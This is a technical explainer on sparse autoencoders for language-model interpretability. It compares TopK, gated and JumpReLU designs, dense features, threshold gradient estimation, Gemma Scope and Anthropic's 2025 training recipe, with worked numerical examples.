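Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly published the comparison in Anthropic's June 2024 update. They wanted to check that the gains in L0 and squared error were real and that the features had not become worse. In February, Anthropic's tanh penalty had improved the same kind of measurements but made the features much harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's raters had already found gated and standard features similarly interpretable, but Cunningham and Conerly knew of no such comparison for TopK.

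Anthropic initialized each encoder as a copy of its decoder for both gated and TopK autoencoders. The TopK decoder columns stayed at length 1, while the gated columns could have any length, as in Anthropic's April recipe. Because their length was unconstrained, the gated columns kept shrinking during training, and the scale $\mathbf{r}_{\text{mag}}$ kept growing, when the decoder was frozen in the auxiliary term of the gated loss. Anthropic therefore had to unfreeze the decoder in that term, as Google DeepMind did a month later.

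An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature has strength 2, the gate pre-activation is 1, the magnitude is 2, the column has length 1, and $\lambda=2$. If the column shrinks to half its length and the magnitude doubles, the three parts of the loss change as follows:

| | Column length 1 | Column length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Length-weighted penalty | 2 | 1 |
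| Auxiliary error | 1 | 2.25 |
| Total | 3 | 3.25 |

Shortening the column increases the total loss, but only through the auxiliary term, which gives a frozen decoder no gradient. If the decoder is not frozen and the column has length 1, the auxiliary term's push to lengthen the column exactly cancels the penalty's push to shorten it.

Google DeepMind's finding that freezing helps is consistent with this, because its original gated autoencoders had columns fixed at length 1, which the penalty could not shrink. Anthropic's version lacks the benefit of freezing, so its gated autoencoders may have performed slightly worse than the design allows.

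The comparison also favored the standard autoencoders because Anthropic had put much more work into tuning them, and because Cunningham and Conerly had not implemented OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead features.

### Reconstruction and feature density

Gated and TopK autoencoders performed about equally well, and both had much lower squared error than standard ones at the same L0. These results confirmed Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's claims on Anthropic's models.

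The designs differed more in how often individual features were active:

| Run | L0 | Features active on over 1% of tokens | Features active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $K=50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $K=20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The gated and standard runs are the easiest to compare because they have nearly the same L0. The gated run has 14 times as many features with density above 0.1% as the standard run, but slightly fewer above 1%. Cunningham and Conerly write that both new designs have more dense features than the standard one, but for the gated run this is true only at the lower cutoff. TopK has more than the standard run at both cutoffs. With $K=20$, it has nearly seven times as many features above 1% as the gated run, even though its L0 is only about half as high.

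The table also implies that, in the standard run, more than half of the 38 features active on an average token come from rare features, each active on fewer than one token in a thousand. The densities of all features add up to L0, which is 38 here. The 13 densest features can contribute at most 13 to that total, and the next 347, each active on at most 1% of tokens, can contribute at most 3.5.

The penalties may explain part of the difference between TopK and gated autoencoders. A gated autoencoder applies the L1 penalty to a frequent feature every time its gate opens, while a TopK autoencoder applies no extra penalty however often a feature is active, as long as it is among the $K$ largest.

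### Blind and automated ratings

To compare interpretability, Anthropic's team scored 100 features by hand without knowing which run each came from. For each feature, the raters saw the text where it was most active, along with examples from seven lower ranges of activation. They gave two scores from 1 to 5:

| Score | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A clear pattern with no exceptions | Varied contexts with an interesting common theme, such as feelings of togetherness |
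| 4 | A clear pattern with one or two exceptions | High-level structure, such as return statements in code |
| 3 | A clear pattern with quite a few exceptions | A phrase or category, such as website addresses |
| 2 | A broad theme without much structure | One word across languages or spellings, such as mentions of dogs |
| 1 | No visible pattern | A single token, such as an opening parenthesis |

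The second scale matters because a feature for a single token can be perfectly consistent and still reveal little about the language model.

The team found no discernible difference between the runs and concluded that any real difference must be slight. That conclusion is a little strong for a sample of 100 features. If the sample covered four runs equally, each run would have 25 features, and one feature scoring 1 instead of 5 would lower its run's average by 0.16. Cunningham and Conerly warn that a couple of unintelligible features could greatly affect the consistency scores, so their error bars were probably too narrow.

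The raters did not see the weakest activations, because gated and TopK features have a noticeably different pattern of weak activations from standard ones, which would have revealed which design a feature came from. Cunningham and Conerly also doubted whether weak activations need to be interpretable. But the designs differ most in their weak activations, because gates and TopK remove many that a standard autoencoder keeps. The blind test therefore could not show whether removing them makes features easier to interpret.

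Gao and colleagues compared TopK and standard autoencoders on GPT-2. They used an automatic method that describes a feature as a set of short token patterns, based on a random sample of its activations, including weak ones. At a similar L0, the descriptions matched more than 1.5 times as large a share of a feature's activations for TopK features as for standard features. The TopK descriptions were only slightly more likely to match text where the feature was inactive. This suggests that standard features have more activations that don't fit their main pattern. The method can describe only simple patterns, so the comparison provides little evidence about abstract features.

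Anthropic's team also ran an automated interpretability test on 200 to 250 features from each of four runs. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then predicted the feature's activations from that explanation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A gated run with $\lambda=5$ and a TopK run with $K=20$ scored as well as a standard run with $\lambda=10$. The standard run had a lower L0, which usually makes features easier to interpret, but its squared error was far worse. Cunningham and Conerly caution that a feature with fewer weak activations may score higher because its behavior is easier to predict, even if its strong activations are no more interpretable.

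### Dense features at high and low K

A random sample of features rarely includes the densest ones. If the $K=50$ run in the density table had 256,000 features, a sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including any of its 261 features with density above 1%. Because dense features also affect reconstruction more than most, Anthropic's team examined them separately.

In a run with $K=100$, dozens of features were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most seemed uninterpretable. Some other runs with high $K$ had several features that were active on 20–50% of tokens with no clear explanation. The densest features looked much better in a run with $K=20$ and 256,000 features on an 18-layer model. Cunningham and Conerly concluded that reducing shrinkage commonly produces dense features, and that these are a problem at high L0 but not at low L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later found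 that dense features in JumpReLU autoencoders also became more interpretable as L0 fell.

OpenAI's work suggests that a high $K$ might cause trouble because, as $K$ approaches the length of the activation vector, an autoencoder can reconstruct well by keeping a few hundred general directions active most of the time, much as principal component analysis would. On GPT-2, whose vectors have length 768, Gao and colleagues saw such solutions begin at around $K=256$ and become pronounced at $K=512$. Anthropic's trouble at $K=100$ might be an early form of this problem, but neither team tested this.

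Because of the result at low $K$, Anthropic now thought that the dense features of its tanh autoencoders might have been less harmful than it had believed in February, at least for large dictionaries with low L0. The team inferred this from other designs and did not report training new tanh autoencoders. The densest tanh features had been active on more than 10% of tokens, which is closer to the bad run at $K=100$ than to the good one at $K=20$. The evidence therefore supports trying tanh again at a lower L0, but it doesn't show that the February autoencoders were good.

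Cunningham and Conerly advised aiming for a lower L0, which the new designs allow because they reconstruct better. But two of OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 gave better results at a higher L0. Individual features were best at recognizing known concepts when L0 was between 64 and 128, and switching off a feature changed the fewest output tokens when L0 was between 128 and 256. The L0 that gives the most readable features may therefore be too low for other uses.

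### Later evidence on dense features

Some features may be dense because the language model uses the same information on most tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the two densest features in their GPT-2 autoencoders were always the same two. One grew more active toward the end of the context and the other toward the beginning, so both tracked position. They also found pairs of dense features with nearly opposite directions, and suspected that one feature in each pair existed only to cancel stray activations of the other.

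*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) instead interprets these pairs as representing a quantity that varies in both directions along one line. An autoencoder needs two features for this because a feature's activation cannot be negative. The paper reports the same pairing in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on two language models.

They also tested whether dense features are produced by training alone. They removed the directions spanned by the dense features of a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder from the activation vectors, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. The dense features therefore reflect something in the language model's activations, although the test doesn't show that a person can interpret what they reflect.

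Sun and colleagues examined the dense features one group at a time. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others, near the end of the model, raise the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair strongly affects how certain the model's next-token prediction is. A group in the middle layers seems to mark the current topic, whatever it is, so the same feature can stand for casinos in one passage and healthcare in another. Together, these groups account for less than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

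Anthropic also changed its view of dense features, which its team wrote in April 2025 that it had often assumed were noise. The team examined the ten densest features of a transcoder with 30 million features. (A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input.) It found plausible interpretations for six of them, many related to punctuation or grammar. With so many features available, the team would have expected the dense ones to split into rarer ones. Because they had not, it suspected that all ten had some interpretable role.

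In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that denser features were less interpretable at every level of sparsity. They also showed how an average over randomly chosen features can hide this. Suppose 1,000 uninterpretable features do all the reconstruction for most tokens, while another 99,000 each respond to one particular pair of tokens. Then 99% of a random sample would look interpretable. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by its density. Anthropic's automated test did not weight features this way.

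They point out that a penalty on L0 does nothing to discourage dense features, since it depends only on the total of the densities. Two features with densities of 0.1 and 0.1 cost the same as two with 0.19 and 0.01. Smith and colleagues therefore added a term that grows with the square of the density. If $\rho_i$ is the density of feature $i$ and $\rho_0$ is a chosen scale, the penalty is proportional to

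$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i\left(1+\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_0}\right)$$

With $\rho_0=0.1$, the penalty is 0.40 for the first pair and 0.56 for the second. In JumpReLU autoencoders, this penalty removed most of the dense features with only a small increase in reconstruction error. But Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement. Some dense features may be meaningful in ways nobody has worked out yet, and the penalty may just split an uninterpretable dense feature into several rarer ones that are also uninterpretable.

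### Whether lower error means a better dictionary

Cunningham and Conerly considered gated and TopK autoencoders strong alternatives to the standard design that were unlikely to make features worse. They were less sure that the new dictionaries were better. A method that only corrected shrinkage would lower the squared error considerably without changing any feature direction.

There is some evidence that the gated and TopK designs do more than correct shrinkage. Google DeepMind's test with a frozen standard autoencoder showed that correcting shrinkage explains little of the gated design's advantage. When Gao and colleagues searched for the best activations without changing the decoder or the set of active features, they closed only part of the gap between standard and TopK autoencoders. TopK must therefore also have had better directions or a better choice of active features. Both tests,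 however, measured only reconstruction quality.

As a more direct measure, Gao and colleagues also tested how well the best single feature did on each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or whether a review is positive. TopK autoencoders generally did better than standard ones. Cunningham and Conerly called the method principled, but said it was unclear which concepts should have their own clean feature. If a language model represents a concept as a combination of simpler ones, a good dictionary might have no single feature for it and so score poorly on that task.

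## JumpReLU autoencoders and how their thresholds are trained

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's team published a simpler successor to its gated autoencoder. A gated encoder with shared weights already behaves like a JumpReLU, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped the gate and gave a standard encoder one learned threshold per feature. If $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation of feature $i$ and $\theta_i>0$ is its threshold, the activation is

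$$f_i=\begin{cases}\pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i>\theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The loss penalizes the number of active features directly:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0$$

Here $\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0$ is the number of features active on the token, and L0 is its average over tokens. Each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss whether its activation is 0.1 or 10, so the penalty causes no shrinkage.

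JumpReLU autoencoders do not need the auxiliary reconstruction task that trains the gate in gated autoencoders, or the second decoder pass that task requires. They also avoid the partial sort that TopK performs on every token, because each feature's activation depends only on its own pre-activation and threshold.

The activation function itself was several years old. The hard part was training the thresholds, and most of the paper's theory is about that.

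### Why one input gives no gradient

Suppose an input contains a single feature at strength 1.5, the feature's decoder column has length 1, and $\lambda=0.8$. If the threshold is below 1.5, the feature is active and the reconstruction is perfect, so the loss is 0.8. If the threshold is above 1.5, the feature is off and the loss is the squared error, $1.5^2=2.25$. The loss is flat on both sides of this jump, so its gradient with respect to the threshold is zero there, and ordinary training would never move the threshold from its starting value.

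The encoder and decoder weights receive a gradient from the reconstruction error but none from the L0 penalty, so they learn only to reconstruct, and only the thresholds respond to $\lambda$. TopK works in much the same way, except that a fixed $K$ controls sparsity instead of the thresholds.

### The average loss does have a slope

Training is meant to lower the average loss over all inputs. This average changes smoothly with the threshold because each input's loss jumps at a different threshold value, the one equal to its pre-activation.

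Suppose the threshold rises from 1.00 to 1.01, and 50 of 10,000 inputs have pre-activations between those values. The feature turns off on those 50 inputs, and the others are unaffected. On each of the 50, the squared error rises by about 1 and the penalty falls by 0.8, so the loss rises by about 0.2. Averaged over all 10,000 inputs, the rise is $50\times0.2/10{,}000=0.001$. Dividing by the threshold change of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.1.

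Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the general formula:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i}=\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\mathbf{x})\,\big|\,\pi_i(\mathbf{x})=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

It has three ingredients:

- $J_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the reconstruction benefit, the amount by which switching on feature $i$ at strength $\theta_i$ lowers the squared error. The formula averages it over only those inputs whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold. In the example it is 1.
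- $\lambda$ is the penalty saved by switching the feature off.
- $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how many inputs a small move affects. In the example, 50 of 10,000 inputs lie in an interval of width 0.01, so the density is 0.5.

The formula gives $(1-0.8)\times0.5=0.1$, as before. The density can't be negative, so it affects how fast the threshold moves but not its direction. When the benefit at the threshold exceeds $\lambda$, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold, which lets more inputs through. The threshold rises when the benefit is smaller than $\lambda$ and settles where the two are equal.

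If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the reconstruction error with feature $i$ left out, the benefit is

$$J_i=\lVert\mathbf{r}_i\rVert_2^2-\lVert\mathbf{r}_i-\theta_i\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2^2$$

For a feature with no interference and a column of length 1, this is $\theta_i^2$, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$, or 0.89 in the example. That matches the optimal cutoff for a fixed penalty per active feature. Interference raises the threshold. Suppose only half the inputs with a pre-activation near 1 contain the feature. Activating the feature lowers the squared error by 1 on those inputs and raises it by 1 on the false alarms, so the average benefit is zero. Since this is below $\lambda$, the threshold rises until it excludes enough false alarms for the average benefit at the threshold to reach $\lambda$.

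### Estimating the slope from a batch

A batch almost never contains an input exactly at the threshold, so the team uses inputs that are close to it. The closeness is set by a window of width $\varepsilon$ centered on the threshold. For a batch of $N$ inputs the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{|\pi_i(\mathbf{x})-\theta_i|<\varepsilon/2}\big(I_i(\mathbf{x})-\lambda\big),\qquad I_i(\mathbf{x})=2\,(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\theta_i$$

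Here $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error. $I_i$ approximates the benefit $J_i$ and is easy to compute because it uses the reconstruction the autoencoder has just made. It overestimates $J_i$ for inputs just below the threshold, where the feature is missing from $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and underestimates it for inputs just above. These errors cancel over a narrow window that spans both sides of the threshold.

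The code implements this with a straight-through estimator. The forward pass computes the activations and penalty with the true jumps, and the backward pass substitutes a made-up derivative for each jump. For the step function that counts active features, the derivative with respect to $\theta_i$ is $-1/\varepsilon$ inside the window and zero outside. For the activation it is $-\theta_i/\varepsilon$ inside the window, because an input that falls below the threshold loses an activation of about $\theta_i$. Straight-through estimators often have no justification beyond working in practice, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that averaging these substitute gradients over a batch gives exactly the estimate above, which uses a standard statistical method called kernel density estimation.

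A batch of eight inputs shows the arithmetic. Let $\theta=1$, $\lambda=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, so the window runs from 0.9 to 1.1. To keep things simple, only one feature is involved and its pre-activation equals the true amount of the feature in the input. Three inputs have pre-activations of −0.4, −0.1 and 2.4, far from the threshold. The other five are:

| Pre-activation | Feature active? | $I$ | $I-\lambda$ | In the window? |
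|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | 0.6 | −0.2 | No |
| 0.6 | No | 1.2 | 0.4 | No |
| 0.95 | No | 1.9 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1.05 | Yes | 0 | −0.8 | Yes |
| 1.7 | Yes | 0 | −0.8 | No |

The two inputs in the window add up to 0.3, and dividing by $N\varepsilon=1.6$ gives a slope of about 0.19. The slope is positive, so training lowers the threshold toward its best value of 0.89.

### Choosing the width of the window

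With $\varepsilon=0.02$, the window runs from 0.99 to 1.01 and no input in the batch falls inside it, so the estimate is zero. A single input at 1.005 would make the estimate −5, while one at 0.995 would instead make it about +7.4. With a window this narrow, the estimate is usually zero but occasionally large, and it can have either sign.

With $\varepsilon=1.6$, the window includes all five inputs in the table. Their contributions add up to −0.3, giving a slope of −0.02, so training would now *raise* the threshold. The estimate is steadier but wrong, because an input at 0.3 contains little information about what happens at 1.

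*Gemma Scope* reports both failures in practice. When $\varepsilon$ was too large, the autoencoders were sparse but reconstructed less well than they could have. When it was too small, the thresholds failed to train and the autoencoders were not sparse. A value of 0.001 worked across several layers and sites, on data scaled to an average squared length of 1. Few inputs in a batch of 4,096 can fall in such a narrow window, so the estimate of the threshold's gradient is noisy. But each step moves the threshold only slightly, so much of the noise averages out over about two million steps.

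The default window counts every input inside it equally, but smoother shapes that give more weight to inputs near the threshold produced nearly the same frontier in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' tests. They start every threshold at 0.001 as well, and train its logarithm so that the threshold can't become negative. They suspect there are more principled ways to choose $\varepsilon$.

The right window width depends on the scale of the data, since the window is measured in units of pre-activation. If the activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B had length $\sqrt{n}$, as in Anthropic's convention, instead of 1, the same window would be about 0.048 wide. The coefficient $\lambda$ would have to be $n$ times as large, because the squared error grows with the square of the scale while the count of active features doesn't change. With an L1 penalty, it would have to be only $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. On artificial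 data, *SynthSAEBench* set both the starting threshold and the window width to 1.0, a thousand times the usual values.

Threshold training does not always transfer easily to other networks. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) tried it in a related network that steers a language model by adjusting its features. The thresholds only trained effectively at learning rates about a thousand times higher than those workable for the other weights, and the result was no better than with a plain L1 penalty. The tuning budget was small and the task was different, so this is weak evidence about autoencoders, but it suggests that the default settings work less generally than their success on Gemma might imply.

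### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, and each run used 8 billion tokens, by which point the training curves had flattened. They trained one version of the gated autoencoders with the original loss and another with the length-weighted penalty. For the TopK autoencoders, they included OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead features. They therefore used the best known training methods for both gated and TopK autoencoders, which Anthropic had not done in its June comparison.

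The main measure was the increase in the language model's cross-entropy when reconstructions replaced the original activations. It needs no zero baseline, so it avoids the inflated scores that the "loss recovered" metric gives on the residual stream. At equal L0, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations more faithfully than gated ones, and they matched TopK autoencoders or, often, did slightly better. The paper describes the design as "a mild improvement", which seems right. JumpReLU's simpler training step may be a bigger advantage over TopK than its small gain in reconstruction.

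Part of the gain over gated autoencoders comes from the L0 penalty. When the team replaced it with an L1 penalty, the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction got worse.

Few JumpReLU features died, even without resampling or an auxiliary loss. The paper counts a feature as dead if it is active on fewer than one token in 10 million, over a sample of about 10 million tokens. TopK also had few dead features by this measure. The JumpReLU result is a little surprising, because a feature whose pre-activations all lie far below its threshold gets no gradient. Starting the thresholds close to zero and copying the decoder directions into the encoder presumably lets most features become useful before they can get stuck, but the paper doesn't test those two choices separately.

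All the published results come from one language model. The team says early experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results, but doesn't give numbers.

### Human and automated ratings

The interpretability study used 81 autoencoders, covering every combination of design, site and layer at L0 values near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one feature from every autoencoder, in random order, for a total of 405 ratings. They saw examples from the whole range of a feature's activations and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature mostly had a single meaning. The answers were distributed similarly for all three designs.

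Each design got 135 ratings. If about half the answers were "yes", the margin of error would be around 8 percentage points either way, so a modest difference between designs could have gone undetected, but not a collapse like the one Anthropic saw with its tanh penalty.

The automated study was far larger, covering 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote an explanation of each feature and then used it to predict the feature's activations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated autoencoders, but this difference was much smaller than the variation among features within each design. Features from an untrained JumpReLU autoencoder scored much lower, but still clearly above zero.

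The scores are probably too high, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation. An explanation could therefore score well by describing those passages rather than the feature. This problem affects all three designs, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the scores.

### Features active on more than a tenth of tokens

The clearest drawback of JumpReLU autoencoders is that they have more very dense features, meaning features active on over 10% of tokens, than gated ones. At every layer and density cutoff, JumpReLU had about as many dense features as TopK or fewer, and it had almost none in the sparsest runs. With the cutoff at 1% of tokens, the gated autoencoders had as many dense features as JumpReLU, and considerably more when L0 was high. At an L0 of about 70, the gated dictionaries had an extra group of features with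 densities between 1% and 10%, while JumpReLU and TopK had a small group above 10%.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that features active on more than 10% of tokens always made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary. Someone browsing features at random would therefore rarely see one, but they could still be a large share of the features active on a given token. In a dictionary of 131,072, 0.06% is about 78 features. If these were active on 30% of tokens on average, they would account for about 23 of the features active on a typical token, out of a total (L0) that was below 100 in all these runs.

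Dense features might also explain JumpReLU's lead if, as the paper suggests, gated autoencoders already perform nearly as well as is possible without such features.

Smith and colleagues' penalty on squared density removes most of the dense features. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions of JumpReLU autoencoders trained with this penalty still compared well with those of gated and TopK autoencoders at a given L0. So at least on that layer, JumpReLU's advantage does not seem to depend on very dense features.

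The penalty is easy to add because the density of a feature is the batch average of the same step function that L0 counts. The same window therefore supplies its gradient. In the formula for the slope, $\lambda$ becomes

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{2\rho_i}{\rho_0}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the density of the feature and $\rho_0$ the chosen scale. With $\rho_0=0.1$, a feature active on one token in five has to provide five times the usual benefit to stay active at its threshold. For a feature active on one token in a thousand, the requirement rises by only 2%. Smith and colleagues considered penalizing the squared density alone, but that puts too little pressure on rare features and squeezes all the densities toward the average.

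When the team weighted interpretability scores by density, the modified autoencoders tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU ones. Gated autoencoders scored best at low L0. The modified autoencoders became more interpretable as L0 rose beyond a certain point, which the team could not explain.

A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the write-up of this experiment, objected that the penalty is ad hoc. Some dense features may be the axes of a space that the language model uses on most tokens. Splitting them into rarer features could raise the interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model. Sun and colleagues, a group that includes Rajamanoharan, raise the same objection because they found that dense features reflect something in the model's activations and that longer training did not reduce their number. Unless someone can tell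 the meaningful dense features from the noisy ones, a penalty that treats them all alike will remove some of each.

### Training to a chosen L0

With the basic loss, researchers must try several values of $\lambda$ to reach a particular L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the same substitute gradients can train a JumpReLU autoencoder toward a target $L^\star$, using the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0}{L^\star}-1\right)^2$$

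The penalty raises the thresholds when too many features are active and lowers them when too few are. Autoencoders trained with $\lambda=1$ on the residual stream at layer 20 ended close to their targets and on about the same frontier as before.

As written, the penalty applies to each token's count of active features, not just to the average count. With a target of 50, a token with 20 active features and another with 80 average out to the target, but each still incurs a penalty of 0.36. This works against one of JumpReLU's advantages over TopK, which is that it can use more features on complicated tokens. Averaging the count over a batch before squaring would avoid the problem.

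The L0 target is also enforced less strictly than TopK's. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the pre-activations of autoencoders with a target L0 of 256. At the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed features below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another setting, L0 exceeded the target by 30%. TopK and BatchTopK kept their sparsity throughout because it is fixed by construction.

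### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

JumpReLU is widely used in large part because Google DeepMind has freely released autoencoders that use it. *Gemma Scope*, released in August 2024, covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. It includes more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels, with widths from about 16,000 to a million features. The smallest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and the largest on 16 billion. The project used more than a fifth of the compute that trained GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activation vectors on disk. Saving the activations took much less compute than running the language model again for each new autoencoder.

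The team chose JumpReLU because its frontier is slightly better and the number of active features can vary between tokens. Apart from the thresholds, the settings combine the two Anthropic recipes. Decoder columns stay at length 1 and the encoder subtracts the decoder bias, as in the October 2023 recipe. The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose and $\lambda$ warms up over the first 10,000 steps, much as in the April 2024 recipe.

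Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's release post, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, including those of transcoders and models that span several layers. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes three changes to the loss: a penalty around a target L0, an additional penalty on dense features, and a version of the nested Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. The window is still 0.001 wide, but the warm-up is five times as long.

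McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper, write the target penalty as

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\big(\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0-L^\star\big)^2$$

The factor $2/L^\star$ is meant to make the push toward sparsity roughly equal to the ordinary penalty's when L0 is twice the target. But the printed formula makes it four times as strong at that point, and equal when L0 is 1.25 times the target, so the constant is worth checking before reimplementing the formula.

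With an aggressive density penalty, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues found that denser features were slightly less interpretable in an automated test, which gives some support for removing them. They don't report what information the autoencoders lost by removing these features, and Sun and colleagues' findings suggest that some real information was lost.

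Both JumpReLU and TopK are in use, even for closely related models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses JumpReLU for Qwen3, while *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses TopK, with $K$ set to 50 or 100, for seven models from the Qwen3 family and its successor.

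## The January 2025 recipe and its later use

In January 2025, Anthropic replaced the ReLU and L1 penalty of its April 2024 recipe with JumpReLU and a tanh penalty, and added a small loss to keep features alive. The team included people who had written the 2024 note on the tanh penalty and people who had written the June comparison of gated and TopK autoencoders. Anthropic offered the recipe as a starting point for other groups and said it had not extensively tested the individual choices.

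A feature is active when its pre-activation $\pi_i$ exceeds its threshold $\theta_i$, as in Google DeepMind's design, and training adjusts the logarithm of the threshold, $t_i=\ln\theta_i$. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda_S\sum_{i=1}^{m}\tanh\big(c\,f_i\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\big)+\lambda_P\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i-\pi_i)\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2$$

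For an autoencoder, the target $\mathbf{y}$ is the input $\mathbf{x}$. The recipe uses a separate symbol because it also covers networks that predict one set of activation vectors from another. The second term is the sparsity penalty, with $c=4$. Anthropic calls the third term the pre-act loss and sets $\lambda_P$ to $3\times10^{-6}$.

### Strong, borderline and silent features

Take a feature with a threshold of 1 and a decoder column of length 1, and let $\lambda_S=20$. The two penalties then depend on the pre-activation as follows:

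| Feature | Pre-activation | Sparsity penalty | Pre-act loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 20.00 | 0 |
| Just above the threshold | 1.05 | 19.99 | 0 |
| Just below the threshold | 0.95 | 0 | $1.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Silent | −2 | 0 | $9\times10^{-6}$ |

The strong feature has nearly the same penalty as the one just above the threshold, because tanh has leveled off by the time its input reaches 4. The penalty therefore causes almost no shrinkage and is effectively a constant 20 for each active feature, much like Google DeepMind's L0 penalty.

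The penalty on the borderline feature is larger than the reduction in reconstruction error it brings. As with an L0 penalty, a feature without interference should be active only if its strength is above the square root of the coefficient, here $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$, so training should raise the threshold. The gradient again comes from inputs in a window around the threshold. Anthropic's window is $\varepsilon=2$ wide, so here it runs from 0 to 2.

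The tanh penalty trains the threshold differently from an L0 penalty. An L0 penalty has its own substitute gradient, which treats inputs on both sides of the threshold alike. The tanh penalty's gradient passes through the activation, so it depends on the slope of tanh at the current activation. That slope is 80 (20 times 4) for an inactive feature but 0.07 at an activation of 1.05. Almost all the pressure to raise the threshold therefore comes from inputs just below it. If pre-activations are spread evenly over the window, this gradient is twice as strong as the true slope of the average penalty, and the excess grows as the threshold rises. The formulas imply this bias, but Anthropic doesn't discuss it.

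Anthropic also applies the substitute gradient to all the parameters, whereas Google DeepMind applies it only to the thresholds. Suppose a feature would be useful on an input, but its pre-activation falls just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would activate the feature on that input, but also on every other input with a similar pre-activation. If the gradient also applies to the encoder, training can instead turn the feature's encoder row toward the inputs where the feature helps.

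The silent feature's pre-activation is outside the window, so the feature gets no gradient from the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty. It still gets a gradient from the pre-act loss, no matter how far its pre-activation is below the threshold.

### How the pre-act loss revives features

Anthropic found this loss "extremely helpful in reducing dead features." Raising the pre-activation or lowering the threshold reduces the loss and brings the feature closer to activating. Shortening the decoder column also reduces the loss but does nothing to revive the feature.

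The pre-act loss has a tiny coefficient because it acts on so many tokens. If a feature is active on one token in 10,000, the loss pushes it up on the other 9,999. Those pushes add up to only about 0.03 per unit of pre-activation, compared with a sparsity penalty of 20 on the one token where the feature is active, so the loss hardly affects a feature that is already useful. For a dead feature, the pre-act loss is the only source of gradient. The Adam optimizer divides each gradient by its recent size, so even a very small gradient can move the encoder bias by nearly the full learning rate each step. At the recipe's default of $2\times10^{-4}$, the bias could rise by 1 in about 5,000 steps.

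Ghost gradients and OpenAI's auxiliary loss train dead features on what the live ones fail to reconstruct. The pre-act loss instead pushes a feature's encoder row toward the current activation vector on each token where the feature is inactive. Over many tokens, these pushes average out to roughly the same direction for every dead feature. The loss therefore reactivates features, but they must learn what to represent from the reconstruction error. It needs no second decoding step and no rule for deciding which features are dead.

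### Setting the initial firing rate

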